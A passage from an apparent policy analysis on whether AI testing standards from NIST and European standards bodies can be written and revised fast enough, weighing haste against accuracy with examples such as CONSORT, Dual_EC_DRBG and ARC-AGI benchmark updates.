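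**Immature science** may be the hardest cause of delay to remove. Engineers already know how to measure a plug, so a committee can quickly agree on a method. In AI, by contrast, NIST's ARIA pilot had no margins of error, and the international network of testing institutes still lists basic questions about evaluation as open. The Council's slides also describe Europe's standards as technically complex and the first of their kind. Paying several laboratories to test the same model and find out why their results differed could help, but reducing the number of committee votes would not.

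UK AISI's experience supports this explanation. The institute has much more money than the center and does not have to wait for a committee, but laboratories still disagree about how to interpret the results.

### Rules for testing last longer than tests

The strongest reason to continue writing testing standards is that good ones do not depend on one set of questions. Whether the questions come from ARC-AGI-3 or its successor, a result is easier to check if the tester reports the model version, the number of attempts and the margin of error.

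Version 1.0 of NIST's risk framework has been in use for almost four years, despite the spread of ChatGPT and AI agents and two presidents with different views of AI. The graphic that NIST published with the draft successor still shows the same four functions. But general advice can last partly because it leaves out difficult details. An instruction to "measure the risk" will not go out of date when a new model comes out, but it also doesn't specify which test to use.

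Medicine has better evidence that a reporting standard can change what people do. CONSORT, the checklist for reporting medical trials, first appeared in 1996 and has been revised three times since. In a 2012 review, Lucy Turner and colleagues found that reports in journals that endorsed the checklist were more complete on 25 of 27 measures than reports in journals that did not, although only five of the differences were statistically significant. Better journals may have been more likely to endorse CONSORT, so the checklist may not explain the whole difference. The review also measured the quality of reports, which can be high even when the trial itself is bad.

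AI testing has no comparable evidence yet. Reuel and colleagues counted missing test settings. Repeating their count after NIST finishes its guidelines would show whether reporting had improved, but not whether NIST caused the improvement.

Testing procedures can go out of date too. Advice on testing chatbots leaves out the extra choices testers must make for agents, and control groups that don't use AI are much harder to find than they were in 2023. A procedure stays useful longer than a benchmark, but if a committee takes five years to approve one, much of its useful life could already be over.

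### When haste makes the problem worse

A hurried committee may agree on a bad method that companies, auditors and regulators then use for years. CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) reports that several members of the European committee made this objection to the emergency measures, warning that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. The hurried drafts cover difficult subjects, including the trustworthiness of AI systems, their datasets and bias.

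A made-up example shows when haste pays. Suppose that a test will stay informative for 36 months after the need appears. A task group can publish it after six months, with a 30% chance that it is misleading, or after 18 months, with a 10% chance. Count each month of a good test as +1 and each month of a misleading one as −1:

| | Publish after 6 months | Publish after 18 months |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody corrects a misleading test | 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 30 = 12 | 0.9 × 18 − 0.1 × 18 = 14.4 |
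| NIST corrects it six months after publication | 0.7 × 30 + 0.3 × (24 − 6) = 26.4 | 0.9 × 18 + 0.1 × (12 − 6) = 16.8 |

Publishing early is slightly worse if errors remain, but much better if someone corrects them quickly. Different assumptions could favour either choice. For example, a month with a misleading test should score far below −1 if the test leads a government to believe that a dangerous model is safe.

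Europe's plan to deal with comments in the next version resembles the second row, but only if that version comes soon. After the committee corrects a standard, the Commission still has to list the new version before companies can use it to show compliance. At the 2026 average, listing would add more than eight months.

A bad method can stay in NIST's guidance for years. In 2006 NIST included the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG in its guidance on encryption. The following year, two Microsoft researchers showed publicly that its designer could have built in a secret way to predict the numbers. NIST did not advise against using it until September 2013, after leaked documents had renewed suspicions about the National Security Agency's role. Haste did not cause the problem, but the case is a good reason to pair any fast way of publishing methods with a fast way of withdrawing them.

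Speed can also reduce public scrutiny. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced on 27 November that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had asked the Commission to ensure more openness from the organisations that write the standards. More openness need not mean more delay, because outsiders who can read drafts early may spot mistakes before they become harder to fix.

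### Have faster methods worked?

The evidence on NIST's zero drafts is not encouraging so far. Sixteen months after announcing the project, NIST had published only an outline of the testing standard. If a committee would normally take 36 months, NIST's work will save time overall only if the committee can now finish in less than 20. That comparison is a little unfair, because someone would have had to prepare a proposal anyway. No zero draft on AI has become an international standard yet, so nobody knows how much committee time one saves. If NIST submitted the testing draft in January 2027 and the committee took the usual three years, the standard would come out in early 2030.

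NIST has had more success with guidance that it publishes in dated editions. It released its classification of attacks on AI systems in January 2024, a new edition in March 2025, and a draft of the 2026 edition in November 2025. The latest draft concentrates on attacks on AI agents, which had become much more important since the first edition. Each edition has a year in its number, so a contract or test report can cite a specific edition. This is good evidence that NIST can revise technical guidance every year or two, but weaker evidence that testing has improved, because the document defines terms and describes attacks without including a test.

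Adding new questions can also keep a test useful for longer. ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 while models were still well short of a perfect score on ARC-AGI-2, so researchers had a harder test before the old one stopped being useful. A public body could likewise add harder held-out questions before models master the old ones. To keep scores comparable, it could include some old questions in the new set and use item response theory to place both sets on one scale of difficulty. The center already uses this statistical method to combine benchmarks.

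The main difficulty is staffing. If each set takes 12 months to write and lasts eight months after release, the body would need at least two teams writing at once, and more experts to check their questions. The writers would also have to guess how capable models will be a year later. If they made the questions too easy, the new set might already be out of date when it is released.

NIST's face recognition tests are the best evidence that a public body can keep hidden tests running for years, although NIST had a ready supply of government photographs for them. Its newer service for AI models has not yet replaced a worn-out test, so there is no evidence of how quickly it could.

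The European Commission has proposed replacing the 2012 regulation that governs standards. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, writes that the current system has adapted poorly to fast-moving technologies, particularly software. The proposal includes a chief standardisation officer, a centre of excellence and wider use of "common specifications", which are technical rules the Commission can adopt without waiting for a standards body. Adach's organisation, OpenForum Europe, supports the proposal partly because it would help open-source developers take part. The AI Act already allows common specifications when standards are late, but the EU postponed the obligations instead. In writing a specification, the Commission would also face the same gaps in the science as a standards committee.

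The emergency measures of October 2025 are a more direct test of whether Europe can speed up. By late October 2026 they had produced at most one success, EN 18286. That standard was already about to enter public consultation when the standards bodies adopted the measures, so the small drafting group probably did not speed it up, though skipping the formal vote may have saved some time. The six delayed drafts that the group was meant to finish will be better evidence, and the standards bodies promised to have them ready by the end of December.
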